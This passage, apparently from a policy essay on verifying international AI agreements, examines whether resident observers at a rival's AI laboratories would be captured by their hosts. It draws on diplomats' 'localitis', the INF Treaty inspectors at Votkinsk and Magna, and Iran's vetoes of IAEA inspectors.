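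But observers far from home have few people to talk to, and the NRC worried about isolation even among inspectors living in their own country. Observers also need the host's permission to enter a building or see a record, and an unfriendly observer may wait longer to get it. Some will take pride in the arrangement and, after two years of showing that rivals can trust each other, won't enjoy writing the report that ends it.

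### Diplomats who take the host's side

Diplomats are also loyal to their country and have careers at home, yet their own colleagues often accuse them of "localitis" or "clientitis", meaning siding with the host. Geoffrey Wiseman, a former Australian diplomat, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* that most foreign services try hard to avoid it, for example by strictly limiting postings and encouraging home leave. He adds that the evidence is largely anecdotes in memoirs.

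Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, include an anecdote from Robert Goldberg, an American diplomat who served in New Delhi, about the US ambassadors to India and Pakistan. He said the two sent Washington "very different perspectives on South Asia", and each seemed to have a vested interest in demolishing the other's arguments. Working for the same government hadn't stopped them from splitting along the same lines as their host countries.

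Malis and Thrall suggest several causes. Governments may choose envoys who already like the host country, contact with its people may win over others, and envoys advance their careers by maintaining good relations. Diplomats have sometimes failed to report developments that might damage the relationship, and if an observer did the same, a clean report would be worthless.

A study by the political scientist David Lindsey found that diplomats were substantially more lenient with visa applications from their host country's citizens than officers based elsewhere. This is better evidence than memoirs because it compares decisions. But granting a visa is a much smaller favour than hiding a breach from one's own government, which would be close to treason.

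In an earlier study, *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) measured the harm done by replacing ambassadors. Drawing on earlier scholarship, he assumed that ambassadors usually want good relations with the host country more than anyone else in the US government does. When one leaves, the government lacks its strongest advocate for good relations until a successor settles in. The US normally replaces ambassadors every three years, so one who arrived three years ago is likely to leave now, whatever the state of relations. Malis used this schedule to separate the effects of departures from the effects of the quarrels that sometimes cause them.

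In data going back to 1960, a change of US ambassador raised the chance of a militarised dispute between the US and the host country that year by about 2.2 percentage points. Such disputes include threatening or displaying force as well as using it. In years without a change, countries with normal US relations entered one about 1 percent of the time. US exports to the host also fell by about 10 percent when the ambassador changed. These estimates are imprecise, and a simpler comparison puts the rise in the chance of a dispute at 0.9 points and the fall in exports at 2.3 percent.

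The study assumes ambassadors' sympathy rather than measuring it, so it doesn't show that they grow more sympathetic with time. It does suggest that rotation carries a risk that domestic agencies don't face. An observer's departure could remove the one person able to convince a nervous government that a large purchase of chips was innocent. Embassies typically went about 100 days without an ambassador, so a state that rotates its observers should send each replacement before the current one leaves.

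Rotation also loses knowledge. In the mid-1970s Henry Kissinger tried to cure localitis by moving diplomats to new regions, and The Foreign Service Journal (2006) remarked that others might prefer to call it "expertise". Arias's research on diplomats at the UN, reported by Lehigh University, found that they were most effective if they stayed five to eight years, and less effective after that. A three-year limit may well move people before they are at their best, though being effective at the UN isn't the same as being candid about a host.

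### Living beside the other side's missile plant

The closest precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans moved to Votkinsk, near the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. They watched the gates day and night but could not enter the plants. The monitoring lasted until May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*.

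The inspectors' work at Votkinsk left little room for sympathy to affect their findings. The plant still made the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage, which was 3.07 metres long on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister. AI observers could do similar work if they were checking a promise about something countable, such as the number of chips in a building. They would have to use far more discretion to judge whether a training run is dangerous.

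The team leaders rotated quickly. Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell took turns commanding the Americans every three to four weeks for the first 16 months, and most later commanders served for one to three months at a time, according to FAS. Many leaders came back, including Colonel Anatoly Samarin, who led the Soviet team four times in three years. This gave each site a fresh perspective without losing much experience. The pattern that looked safest in the FDA study was similar, with investigators returning to a plant after a colleague had inspected it.

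Some of the other staff stayed much longer. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who also took 12-hour shifts watching the gate, was still at Votkinsk 21 months after she started.

Friendships formed despite the rotation. In 1989 the Americans invited Soviet officials and their families to a Fourth of July picnic. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports at least half a dozen marriages from the Votkinsk site, and some people nicknamed the treaty the "International Nuptial Foundation".

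The Americans still objected when the Soviets denied them something they thought the treaty guaranteed. By early 1990 the Americans had installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine for measuring missiles inside their railcars. The Soviets hadn't agreed that it was ready, and worried that it might reveal details of the missile's design. When a missile left the plant on 1 March, the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused.

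The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls that the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor while everyone threw a foam football around.

On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and had the canister opened. The missile appeared to be a legal SS-25. Two more railcars left unscanned that day over American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested officially, experts from both countries met at Votkinsk, and the machine was scanning missiles by the end of the month.

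This is good evidence that people can play football with their hosts and still report them. But this case was easy to report, because the refusal happened in plain view and politicians in Washington were already complaining about delays to the machine. A captured observer would be more likely to fail to report something ambiguous that nobody at home knew about.

### The host's say over who comes

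A host can also influence observers by turning away the ones it doesn't want. The INF Treaty's inspection rules, reproduced by FAS, gave a host 20 days to reject any proposed resident inspector as "unacceptable". START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, allowed objections to inspectors only on specified grounds, according to FAS.

IAEA inspectors need the consent of each state where they work. A state has 30 days to accept or refuse a proposed inspector, according to Nuclear Policy 101. The agency's model agreement also lets the state object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its board.

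Iran has used this power several times. In June 2010 it objected to two inspectors, ten days after the agency issued a report on the country. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA defended the inspectors' impartiality and the report's accuracy. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several more inspectors, who the IAEA (2023) said had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". They made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the move. He later called it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

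Under *22 USC 8162*, the United States also bars nationals of countries it lists as sponsors of terrorism from carrying out these inspections on its territory.

None of this shows that the remaining inspectors became gentler. But if a host removes whoever asks the hardest questions, the observers who are left will be more lenient or less expert on average, even if no individual changes. Observers who want to keep their posts may also go easier on the host after seeing a predecessor removed. Two states could limit this by agreeing on acceptable grounds for refusal, as START did. They probably wouldn't give up the right to refuse observers altogether, because some might be spies.

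### Too hostile, or too closely watched

An observer can also fail by being too unfriendly. In Lindsey's account, as summarised in Wiseman's review, James Gerard, the US ambassador in Berlin from 1913 to 1917, had no sympathy for Germany and no credibility with its government, and became little more than a messenger. Walter Hines Page, his counterpart in London, was a strong anglophile with many British friends and had far more influence. Lindsey concludes that the ideal diplomat partly sympathises with the host. An observer needs less charm than an ambassador, but the host's staff still decide how much to tell the observer.

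National loyalty makes observers more likely to be hostile to their hosts. If an observer's superiors expect cheating, raising an alarm may help the observer's career more than filing another report that finds nothing. A clean report from the hostile observer in the table is very reassuring, but an alarm raises the probability of a breach to only 43 percent. A government that acted on such alarms would be wrong more often than right, and might abandon an agreement that the other side was keeping.

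Hosts have reason to restrict observers' movements. Sanders wrote that 30 people at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission a full day before leaving, often did not get it, and always went out under escort. The Soviets had some reason for restraint because their own inspectors were living in Utah, and they often brought up how the Americans were treating those inspectors.

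The confinement did little harm to the inspections because every missile had to leave through the gate. It would do much more harm at an AI laboratory, where an observer would need to read records and talk to staff, and the host would worry about its code being stolen. Even a loyal observer would leave the rival's estimate at 20 percent if they learned nothing.

Several safeguards against capture make these failures more likely:

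| Safeguard | How it limits capture | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Short postings | Observers have less time to make friends | Newcomers know less and may mistake ordinary work for a breach |
| Bans on socialising | Fewer friendships form | Staff tell the observer less |
| Choosing sceptical people | They arrive with little sympathy for the host | They raise more false alarms, and the host restricts their access |
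| Rewarding observers who find breaches | Reporting helps their careers | So does exaggerating |

Other safeguards have fewer of these drawbacks. Bringing back experienced people after a gap, as the Soviets did in Utah, preserves most of what they know. Having two observers write separate reports can expose one who is hostile to the hosts as well as one who has sided with them. The INF rules also required someone from each side to sign every recorded measurement, which made it harder for either side to dispute the figures later.
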